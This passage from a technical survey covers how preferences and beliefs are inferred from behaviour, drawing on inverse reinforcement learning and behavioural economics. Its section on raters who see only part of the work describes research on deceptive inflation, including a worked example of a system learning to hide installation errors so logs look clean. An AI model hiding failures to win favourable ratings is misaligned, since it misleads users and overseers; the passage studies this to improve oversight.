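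### Exclusion restrictions in training data

Much of the data used to train AI systems has no obvious exclusion restriction. When a human rater picks the better of two answers and nothing later depends on the choice, the record contains no information about the rater's patience. Ordinary web text describes many delayed consequences, but it rarely shows someone making the same choice repeatedly while only those consequences vary.

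Unlike most economists, developers can often create the variation themselves. Suppose a company pays raters a bonus for checking answers carefully. It could vary the size of the bonus at random and pay it immediately to some raters and a month later to others. If v is the value of a dollar, the log-odds of checking carefully are −c + v · bonus when payment is immediate and −c + κv · bonus when it is delayed. Dividing the second slope by the first gives κ. The exclusion restriction is that the bonus does not change how tedious the checking is, which would fail if a large bonus made the work feel more important. Also, a rater who doubted that the delayed bonus would arrive would look impatient.

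Consumer products may offer evidence of present bias. For example, a user might switch off a video service's autoplay in the afternoon, then watch until two in the morning anyway. This is the kind of evidence that Abbring and colleagues recommend. Switching off autoplay restricts later choices and has no immediate benefit, so dislike of the videos does not explain it well.

An estimate from one setting may still be a poor guide to another. Abbring and colleagues report that an earlier study of margarine purchases, by Daljord, Dubé and Kong, estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week by assuming that the prices of rival brands don't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy. At that rate, a reward a year away would be practically worthless, yet people who buy margarine also save for retirement. The estimate probably reflects how little thought shoppers give to next week's margarine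 prices, and an assistant that used it to plan their finances would spend their savings almost immediately.

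## Separating false beliefs and inattention from preferences

Inferring a patience factor of 0.6 for the person deciding whether to work requires rational expectations, the assumption that their beliefs are correct. Without this assumption, comparing tasks A and B identifies only the product of patience and belief. The person could be fully patient but wrongly believe they have only a 60% chance of being allowed to claim the prize.

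### How a false belief passes for a taste

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee.

The same exchange of belief for taste is possible in any softmax model. Suppose the demonstrator has reward r and believes that the next state follows probabilities p̂, while the true probabilities are p. Their long-run values satisfy

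Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E_p̂[V(s′) | s, a].

Now define a second reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β (E_p̂[V(s′) | s, a] − E_p[V(s′) | s, a]).

For someone with this reward and correct beliefs, the long-run value of action a is r̃(s, a) + β E_p[V(s′) | s, a]. The terms in p cancel and leave Q(s, a), so both people choose each action with the same probability in every state. The term added to r is how much the first person overrates the future after the action. An observer who assumes rational expectations counts it as enjoyment of the action.

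A change in the reward can reproduce the effect of any false belief in this way, but the reverse isn't true, because an expected value must lie between the lowest and highest values of V. If the work on task A reduced the reward by 5, even a fully patient person who was certain of being allowed to claim would do it only about 12% of the time, so no belief about the rules could raise that to the observed 58.2%.

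The error matters most when someone corrects the belief. Suppose the student has the same tastes as before (a cost of writing of 1 and a value of 2 for being ahead of schedule) and thinks an evening's writing will put her ahead with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5. She writes on 52.0% of evenings, and an observer who assumes she knows the true probability infers a cost of only 0.46. If an app showed her the true probability, she would write on 38.7% of evenings, but the observer would predict no change.

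Model-free IRL methods average over the recorded next states instead of estimating the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. As the data grow, the average approaches the value of what actually follows each action, but the demonstrator acted on the value of what they expected to follow. With unlimited data, the method would therefore recover r̃. In the study of online serial fiction, for example, readers who kept paying because they expected the next episode to solve a mystery would appear to have enjoyed the episodes that didn't solve it.

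Since r̃ always fits, an observer cannot refute rational expectations using choices from a single environment alone. The observer also needs some independent knowledge of the reward or evidence about beliefs.

### Tennis serves

In a few settings the reward seems obvious. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that a professional tennis player wants to win each game they serve, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The same player serves throughout a game and gets a second attempt whenever the first serve misses. The server wins with at least four points and a lead of two. Before each serve, the server chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right or at the body.

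The method compares two sets of probabilities:

1. The outcomes of past serves show how often a serve in each direction lands in, and how often the server then wins the rally. These probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves.
2. A softmax choice model gives the server's subjective probabilities. Anderson and colleagues look for the beliefs that best fit the record if the server chose directions by acting on them.

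If players had rational expectations, the beliefs inferred from their choices would match the data. But when the model assumed that servers plan for the whole game, the inferred beliefs were nearly always too pessimistic. For example, Pete Sampras's choices implied that he expected to win 75.7% of his service games against Andre Agassi, but in the data he won 88.5%. A model in which servers look ahead only to the end of the current point usually did better. It was preferred for four of ten pairs of elite players, while the whole-game model was preferred for one.

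Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' mistakes mainly to false beliefs rather than an inability to calculate. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by choosing better serve directions, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning a service game from 50% to 62.3%.

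Knowing the reward was not enough to identify the beliefs. The model distinguishes 298 situations, each with a choice among three directions. The choices give two independent frequencies per situation, or 596 in total, but unrestricted beliefs would contain 1,788 probabilities. Anderson and colleagues reduced these to 32 parameters by assuming that beliefs are the same within each broad group of situations, so the inferred beliefs depend on that grouping as well as on the reward.

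There is also some doubt whether the players made mistakes at all. If a server mixes directions optimally against an alert opponent, every direction must offer the same chance of winning. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues reject it for nine of their ten pairs when they allow a serve's chance of winning to depend on earlier directions, but for only two when they don't. They find no significant dependence of this kind for most pairs. With typically 100 to 200 service games per pair, some of the apparent mistakes could be noise. Anderson and colleagues checked their result by simulating other probabilities close to their estimates, and the better strategies kept their advantage. But the simulations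 are centred on the same estimates that the strategies were designed to exploit, so this check may not remove the resulting bias.

The reward itself is open to question too. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Dupuy assumes that players maximise perfectly and interprets their excessive caution as a taste for winning points through rallies. The server in this model maximises

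probability of winning the point + δ · probability of winning it in a rally,

where δ is the extra value of a rally. The estimated δ is positive for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76. Without this taste, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, which would raise expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000, or 13.5%.

Anderson and colleagues fix the reward and infer false beliefs, while Dupuy fixes the beliefs and infers an unusual reward. Both could be right, since they study different decisions, but each explanation could be recast in the other's terms. A server who overestimates how often risky serves miss would also serve cautiously. Part of Dupuy's evidence is that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, but they also need rallies to win points on their opponents' serves. Showing players their own statistics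 would be a better test. They should then take more risks if false beliefs had made them cautious, but not if they simply enjoy rallies.

### Asking people what they expect

Few decisions have a reward as clear as a tennis score, but an observer can often ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski argued that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities instead of assuming what people expect. The question must be about a definite event, so "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that you will be allowed to claim the prize?" is more useful than "Are you optimistic?"

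In the running example, one answer can be enough to separate belief from patience. The patience factor is 0.6 divided by the stated probability, which gives 0.6 for someone who answers 100%, 0.75 for 80%, and 1 for 60%. An answer below 60% would require a patience factor above 1, so the observer would have to doubt either the answer or the rest of the model.

Wiswall and Zafar (2015) combined such questions with an experiment in *Determinants of College Major Choice*. They asked students at New York University what they expected to earn after studying each subject and how likely they were to choose it. They then told the students what graduates really earned and asked again. Comparing each student's answers before and after removes the effect of any taste that stayed the same, such as a love of literature. Wiswall and Zafar found that expected earnings affected the choice of subject but that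 tastes mattered more. Students tend to expect higher earnings in subjects they like, and studies that ignore this would exaggerate the importance of money.

The experiment relies on an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the information changes what students expect without changing what they enjoy. More generally, the method requires that people report the probabilities they act on. Observers can check whether stated beliefs predict later choices, and they can test rational expectations directly by comparing those beliefs with what happens. They can't fully check whether people answer sincerely, because answering is also behaviour. Many people also answer 50% when they mean they have no idea.

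Surveys cover only a few beliefs. A problem with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities, which is too many to ask respondents about, so researchers have to fill the gaps with assumptions about how one belief relates to another.

### Learning beliefs from practice tasks

People often can't state the beliefs that guide their movements, so a survey wouldn't fully reveal them. For example, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, mention evidence that people ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how projectiles move. Their method infers a person's beliefs from their behaviour in tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown.

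The method assumes that the person is a softmax planner who is close to optimal in the world as they imagine it. The observer knows the reward for each practice task and treats the transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equation as unknowns. The method then searches for one set of these probabilities that makes the person's actions across all the tasks as likely as possible.

A single practice task leaves too many possible beliefs about what each key does. If the goal is to reach a square in the corner, an observer can explain any key press by assuming the person thinks that key leads straight there. A second task with a different goal makes this explanation less plausible, because the same key can't lead straight to both squares from the same position. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each key to lead only to states that some real action could reach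 from the current one, as if the person had only mixed up the controls.

In simulations, standard IRL failed to learn the right reward when it assumed the demonstrator knew how the world worked, but succeeded when it used the beliefs this method had inferred. Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could therefore help a player without knowing their goal. It inferred where the player expected a key press to take the craft, then chose the control that would actually take it there.

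The observer can test part of this model by checking whether the beliefs inferred from several practice tasks predict behaviour on another task with a known goal. The observer can't run this check on the task of interest, where the goal is unknown, and must assume that the person's beliefs carry over unchanged. That may be reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot arm and still finds it awkward. It is less reasonable for the student, who may be realistic about cooking but not about deadlines. The method also attributes every systematic error to false beliefs about the environment. Shah and colleagues instead use known rewards to learn the whole planner.

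### Options that people never considered

Someone may also pass over an option because they never noticed it. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who overestimates what a person can do may infer that the person strongly values not doing it. Suppose the person in the running example is fully patient but notices task A only 80% of the time. Since they work 58.2% of the time overall, they must choose to work 72.7% of the times they notice the task. The cost of working is then 2.07, but an observer who assumes they always notice the task infers 2.72.

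In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that prices can reveal inattention even if nobody records what people looked at. Suppose an insurance customer stays with a default plan unless something prompts them to compare it with a rival. Let μ be the probability that they compare, which depends on the default's price p₀. Let p₁ be the rival's price, and let s₀ and s₁ be the observed shares of customers who choose the default and the rival.

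If everyone always compared, softmax choice would make the two cross-price effects equal. A $1 rise in the default's price would increase the rival's share by as much as a $1 rise in the rival's price increased the default's share. Inattention breaks this symmetry because a more expensive default also prompts more people to compare. The difference gives

d ln μ / dp₀ = (∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁) / s₁.

Suppose the rival has a 20% share. If a $1 rise in the default's price adds 1.5 percentage points to the rival's share, while a $1 rise in the rival's price adds only 1.0 to the default's, then each $1 rise in the default's price increases the probability of comparing by 0.5/20, or 2.5% of its current value. To find the probability itself, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that everyone compares once the default becomes expensive enough.

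Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their approach in a laboratory experiment and recovered both preferences and the probabilities of considering each option from final choices alone. Symmetric responses would be evidence against inattention that varies with price, but they would not rule out a fixed share of customers who never compare, because such customers don't affect the symmetry. Asymmetry isn't conclusive evidence of inattention either, since customers who treat a high price as a sign of quality can also cause it.

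Inattention can be a sensible choice when looking takes time or effort. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that infers both a reward and the cost of acquiring information. The method also tests whether any combination of the two could explain the behaviour, so the data can refute the general model.

Wrong assumptions about a person's options can be worse than random error. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan classify the ways a robot can misjudge the set of options from which a person chose. Some are harmless on average, but others lead the robot to infer the opposite of the person's true preferences. Suppose a driver who likes quiet chooses a road with noise level 2 over one with noise level 3. If the robot wrongly assumes that the rejected road had noise level 1, it will infer that the driver likes noise. More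 observations of the same choice will only make it more confident in that conclusion.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the demonstrator knows more than the observer. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the data set omits blood pressure. An observer using standard IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors err 25% of the time. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

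Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors are close to optimal and ask how much missing information would be needed to make them look that way. Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded cases. It then holds this function fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The average size of the adjustments measures the missing information.

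They checked the measure in simulations where they knew what information was missing. In navigation tasks, its average size was 1.2 or 1.1 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the route, and 2.7 when two did. In a cancer treatment simulation, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91, then 1.65, as they hid more of the patient's condition.

They then used real records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure, with hourly measurements of 14 clinical variables. The doctors could give a drug that raises blood pressure, a dose of fluid, both or neither.

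| Information given to the algorithm | Actions matched by standard IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding variables that contained little information about the treatment hardly changed the measure, while including all the variables more than halved it. A measure of missing information should change in this way. The remaining 5.63 may reflect things that doctors saw at the bedside but nobody recorded.

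But the improvement to about 90% is weak evidence that the doctors were right. The method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatment, and a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence of actions, including a careless one. If doctors differ in skill or habit, the method will also attribute those differences to missing information. Benac and colleagues present the doctors' expertise as a prior belief, which the data can't refute. Researchers could learn more by recording what doctors notice at the bedside and checking whether the adjustments shrink when those observations are added to the data.

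### Raters who see only part of the work

Human raters may know less about an AI system's work than the record of it contains. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pieces of a system's work and an algorithm infers a reward from their preferences. Standard methods assume that raters see everything relevant, but a rater who judges a long programming job may see only a summary or the final output.

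*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who form beliefs about what they can't see and compare jobs by the expected reward under those beliefs. If the algorithm ignores these beliefs, the system learns to make its work look as good as possible. Lang and colleagues prove that when the resulting policy is worse than the truly best one, it must, compared with that policy, lead raters to overestimate its work more (deceptive inflation), give up true reward to stop them from underestimating it (overjustification), or both.

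Suppose a system installs a program successfully 60% of the time. A successful installation is worth 1, and a failure with a visible error message is worth 0. The system can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −1 because the user discovers it later, at a bad moment. On average, showing errors is therefore worth 0.6, and hiding them is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The rater sees only the log. When it contains no errors, the rater assigns probability 0.95 to a working installation and 0.05 to a hidden failure. A clean log therefore seems worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A softmax rater prefers it to a log with an error 71.1% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will learn a reward of 0.90 for any clean log, whether or not the program works. Under that reward, showing errors is worth 0.54 and hiding them is worth 0.90, so the system learns to hide them.

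Knowing the rater's beliefs helps, but may not be enough. If a is the value of a working program and b the value of a hidden failure, this comparison shows only that 0.95a + 0.05b = 0.90. All of these rewards satisfy the equation:

| Working program, a | Hidden failure, b | Value of showing errors | Value of hiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.947 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

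A second kind of log can determine a and b if the rater forms a different belief from it. Suppose some logs stop halfway, and the rater then thinks success and hidden failure are equally likely. If the rater has no preference between such a log and one with an error, then 0.5a + 0.5b = 0. This and the earlier equation give a = 1 and b = −1. If the observer wrongly thought the rater put the chance of success at 80% for the half-finished log, the same preferences would give a = 1.2 and b = −4.8. The system would still learn to show errors, but it might also take excessive precautions against hidden failures.

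In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré extend this approach. They characterise which rewards remain possible once the observer has a model of the rater's beliefs, and when only one remains. Because an exact model is unrealistic, they require only that the model "covers" the true one, and they propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems.

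Developers can test the assumption that raters see everything relevant by showing some of them the full record afterwards. If their preferences change, the assumption was false. Developers can also check the belief model by asking raters what they think happened, but they have to repeat this during training because raters' beliefs can change. Once the system hides every error, a clean log means only a 60% chance of success. A rater who realised this would lower the value they assign to a clean log from 0.90 to 0.20, and an algorithm that still assumed the old beliefs would misinterpret the new ratings.

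## Choices assumed to be free of error

An observer who doesn't know what form a person's bias takes can measure it against choices that contain no error or whose purpose is already known. Reddy and colleagues used practice tasks with known goals to infer a person's beliefs, and Shah and colleagues used such tasks to learn the whole planner. Economists use a similar approach when a person's choices contradict each other. The results depend on which choices the observer trusts.

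### Learning the whole planner

Suppose an experimenter replaces the work in task A with a fee that costs the person exactly 1.5, and the person pays it 58.2% of the time. Because the cost is known, the log-odds of 0.33 imply a patience factor of 0.6. The experimenter then offers the same prize for a new job of unknown unpleasantness, which the person accepts 40% of the time. If the patience factor is still 0.6, the job's unpleasantness is 2.23. If the person is more patient about this kind of job, with a factor of 0.9, its unpleasantness is 3.15. The person would accept the job 40% of the time in either case.

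Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. The assumption also does not rule out a demonstrator who has the opposite reward and acts to minimize it, so they add a second assumption, either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

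A value iteration network represents the planner. Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states it can lead to, and the network's structure imitates these updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action in each square. Training changes how it plans, so it can in principle learn to be overconfident or short-sighted. Gradient descent can adjust either the planner or the reward to bring the network's policy closer to the demonstrator's.

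With known rewards, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
2. Hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward in each remaining task until the planner's policy matches the demonstrator's.

Without known rewards, it has three:

1. Generate random tasks with random rewards, compute the best policies, and train the planner to imitate them.
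2. Hold this near-optimal planner fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real demonstrations.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together.

The second algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to initialise the planner. Nothing later penalises the planner for moving away from that starting point, so the method relies on gradient descent settling on a planner that is still fairly close to it.

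The last step can correct the planner only if the starting planner fits the data badly. In the running example, if tasks A and B could have different costs of working, full patience would fit both perfectly, with costs of 2.72 and 2.03, and the algorithm could not improve the fit by reducing the patience factor to 0.6. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the square but not on the action. Each square then has one unknown reward, while the policy supplies four independent probabilities for its five actions, so a wrong planner will usually leave some behaviour unexplained.

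### Results on simulated demonstrators

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with walls, seven squares with non-zero rewards, and a chance of slipping sideways on each move. Of the twelve simulated demonstrators, six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, and a sophisticated one. The other six were softmax versions of these.

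For each demonstrator, the algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy. The algorithm with known rewards used 7,000 of them to train its planner and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues gave it to an optimal planner and measured how much true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with softmax noise | All twelve |
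|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network trained to plan by softmax | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked best on average, mainly because it avoided very low scores. Assuming optimality worked as well as knowing some rewards when the demonstrator made no random errors, but it scored only 8.5% when the demonstrator's only flaw was softmax noise. Knowing some rewards helped most with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it led to scores of 98.5% and 98.8%. The near-optimal start scored only 75.8% and 77.0% on the same two, about the same as assuming softmax, perhaps because these demonstrators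 were too far from optimal.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from a neural network's imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their evidence supports this only for an observer who already has a nearly correct model of the demonstrator, which is a strong assumption when the demonstrators are people. On the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%, but the exact planner had the right model of that demonstrator. It earned 8.7% on the softmax version of the same demonstrator, and its average over all twelve was well below that of either learned planner.

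The scoring was also lenient. As Shah and colleagues point out, an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward on these grids by walking to the best square and staying there. An inferred reward could therefore score well even if it misjudged the other six squares. Those errors would matter only if something blocked the way to the best one.

### Good predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls and left the rewards unchanged. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

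| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

A developer who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have ended up with a worthless reward. The two tests give different results because the prediction test pairs the learned reward with the learned planner, while the other test gives the reward to an optimal planner. Training requires only that the learned pair reproduce the demonstrator's policy. Without a near-optimal start, a high number on a square need not mean that the square is desirable. It could mean "avoid this square" or "turn left at the next wall", as long as the learned planner responds by doing what the demonstrator would do. An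 optimal planner treats high numbers as desirable, so it goes to the wrong places.

The algorithm doesn't seem to have found the mirror image, which is one pair of this kind. A reversed reward would have earned far less than zero, and a mixture of correct and reversed rewards would have made the scores vary much more between runs. The average was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the learned rewards were almost unrelated to what the demonstrators wanted.

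The exact planner's poor predictions are harder to explain. Several moves are often equally good on an open grid, and the demonstrator's choice among them can't be predicted from the reward alone. A flexible network can learn the demonstrator's habits in choosing among them without learning anything about the reward. Ties may not be the whole explanation, since the planner's 25.7% accuracy is barely better than guessing among five actions. But wrong predictions did little harm to the reward score as long as the inferred reward was highest on the right square.

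It is hard to find tasks for which real people's rewards are known. An experimenter can pay participants for reaching a square, but some may care more about finishing early.

### Bets that reveal a mistake

Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent or mistaken. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes starting with decisions where the person's goal is almost certain, such as bets for small sums of money. If a person wants to win and doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands, an observer can infer their beliefs about the coin from their bets. The observer compares those beliefs with the true probabilities, then looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains other choices.

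For example, suppose a bet on tails pays $1 with probability 0.45 if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads pays $1 with probability 0.55 if it lands heads. Someone who bets on tails must think tails has a probability above 55%. If they bet on tails only after a run of heads, and on heads after a run of tails, they probably believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that the other side is "due".

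Knowing about the mistake can reveal preferences that would otherwise be hidden. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a woman who has just seen three heads and chooses between two gambles:

| Gamble | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4 apples | 4 oranges |
| Rejected | 5 oranges | 5 apples |

If she likes both fruits and values each in proportion to the number she gets, an observer who assumes she knows the coin is fair can't explain this choice, because the rejected gamble gives her more of each on average. But if she thinks tails has a probability of 60% and values an orange at more than 3.5 apples, she would choose this gamble, accepting less fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges.

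The same theory can be used to judge which options are good for her. After a fair coin lands heads three times, she chooses a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Her choice is worth $102.50 on average, $2.50 less than the alternative. She would not make this mistake with a fresh coin. Even if the lower payout of each bet were reduced by a dollar, she would choose the bet worth $104.50. She would be better off with the fresh coin, but she might prefer the old one because its bets pay more and she thinks she can predict it.

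This method still requires assumptions that choices can't test. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that well-being may depend on the options available as well as on the one chosen. Someone who always shares when they can may enjoy sharing, or may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity, and they would make the same choices either way. More generally, sufficiently strange preferences can make any combination of behaviour and claims about well-being consistent with perfect rationality. The woman with the coins might simply enjoy betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is contrived and reveals little about her other choices. Their argument is reasonable, but the data can't settle it.

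Mistakes about one's own future tastes are harder to identify because an observer can't check them against a known probability, as with a coin. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which heroin addicts chose how much to pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who had recently had a dose offered less than those who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. The two valuations can't both be right for the same person. One explanation is projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. An observer who accepts this explanation would use the choices people make while craving a dose to measure its value to someone who craves it.

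For other mistakes it may be better to trust the choice made in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic but asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she had judged the pain correctly and lacked the self-control to stick to her plan. Her behaviour shows that she made a mistaken prediction, but not which explanation is correct. Evidence from women who have given birth before could help, because they should be better at predicting the pain. If they still plan to refuse an anaesthetic and then ask for one, underestimating the pain becomes a less plausible explanation.

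### Choices that hold under all conditions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid choosing between such explanations by defining welfare in terms of what people choose, without asking what they really want. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the order of the options, the default or the time of the choice. They call these ancillary conditions, meaning features of a decision that can affect behaviour but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are.

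This relation never cycles, even if the person's choices do. Suppose x were unambiguously chosen over y, y over z, and z over x. If all three were available, the person could not choose y because of x, z because of y, or x because of z, so they would choose nothing. This contradicts the proof's only assumption, that the person would choose something from any finite set of options.

This caution leaves many options unranked. Suppose the person in the running example has a present-bias factor of 0.63 and a discount factor of 0.95, and considers a third task with the same work and a prize worth 2. The later stage is worth 2.13. Leaving shocks aside, working is worth 0.22 less than not working on the day itself, but 0.52 more when the person considers it a day earlier. They would commit to working if asked in advance but refuse if asked on the day, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over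 the other.

Ambiguity can grow quickly with time. Suppose someone counts every future reward at 95% of its full value and has no other impatience. By Bernheim and Rangel's theorem for present bias, a treat worth 1 in thirty days is unambiguously better than a treat today only if today's is worth less than 0.21, and unambiguously worse only if today's is worth more than 0.95. The range is this wide because, if each day brings a slightly larger treat than the day before, the person can foresee giving in tomorrow and so settle for less today. Over a few decades, the relation would leave almost every choice about saving for retirement ambiguous.

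Softmax choice raises another difficulty, because a softmax chooser picks each option some of the time. If this randomness is error, no option is ever unambiguously chosen over another. The randomness could instead reflect real but temporary tastes. Bernheim and Rangel's approach fits this view, because it lets the description of an option include passing states such as hunger or a mood. The analyst can then ask what the person chooses in each mood, but an observer who can't see moods won't know which choices to compare.

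To get more definite answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude suspect choices. Removing choices can't create new conflicts, so the relation ranks at least as many pairs of options as before. They would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood what was available. Suppose someone picks x when hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing and the room is dark. The choice of x is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car make a mistake in this sense, because they would not step out if they noticed the traffic.

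Other rules for excluding choices are less convincing. One is to follow whatever the person chooses most often, but Bernheim and Rangel object that the person may understand the options best in a rare situation. There is also no natural way to count situations. When work is a month away, a present-biased person has thirty days to consider it in advance and only one to consider it as immediate work, but most of the decisions they actually make may be about what to do now.

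### People who ignore the default

An observer often sees each person choose only once, and so can't check whether that person's choices conflict. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about preferences from such data. A frame is a feature of a decision, such as which option is the default, that affects what people choose but not which option they prefer. Goldin and Reck assume that people who would choose the same option under either frame prefer that option, even though the observer can't tell exactly who these people are.

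Suppose a company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. If the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and nobody does the opposite of the default just because it is the default, then:

- 40% of customers would give permission under either policy, because they do so even when refusal is the default.
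- 35% would refuse under either policy, because they do so even when permission is the default.
- The remaining 25% would follow the default.

The consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and 40/75, or 53%, of them are in favour. In general, if Y₀ is the share who choose an option when it isn't the default and Y₁ is the share who choose it when it is, then

share of consistent people who prefer the option = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

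The formula would be biased if some customers always chose against the default. Half of these customers would appear to favour sharing their data and half to oppose it, which would pull the estimate towards 50%. The true share among consistent customers would then be at least 53%.

These customers may not be typical. Without knowing what the others want, an observer can conclude only that between 40% and 65% of all customers are in favour. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily people can resist the default, for example by simplifying the choice, as long as this doesn't change what they prefer. They illustrate the idea with hypothetical numbers:

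| How easy it is to resist the default | Permission, opt-in | Permission, opt-out | Consistent customers | Consistent customers in favour | All customers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% | 40–65% |
| Easier | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% | 45–50% |

Making the choice easier adds 20% of customers to the consistent group, but only a quarter of these newcomers are in favour of sharing their data. At most half of all customers want to share, so the majority in favour among those who were consistent at first was misleading.

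Goldin and Reck apply the formula to an American health care and insurance company that made enrolment the default for its pension plan in 1998. Enrolment among new employees rose from 49.1% before the change to 85.9% after it. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees ignored the default and that 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. Groups of employees who were more likely to ignore the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment, so the figure for the whole workforce is probably lower. It is 75.0% if employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences whether or not they follow the default. It is 69.2% if people follow the default when they have little to gain from resisting it. Both figures suggest that most employees wanted the pension, but they depend on different theories of why people stick with defaults.

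The method can't detect a mistake that people make under every frame. Goldin and Reck's example is workers who choose carefully but give too much weight to the present. They may refuse a pension whatever the default is, and the formula would count the refusal as a preference. In the running example, a person may refuse the third task on the day even though they would have agreed to it a day earlier. Changing the default would not reveal this, so an observer would need to vary the time of the choice too.

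### Who decides what counts as an error

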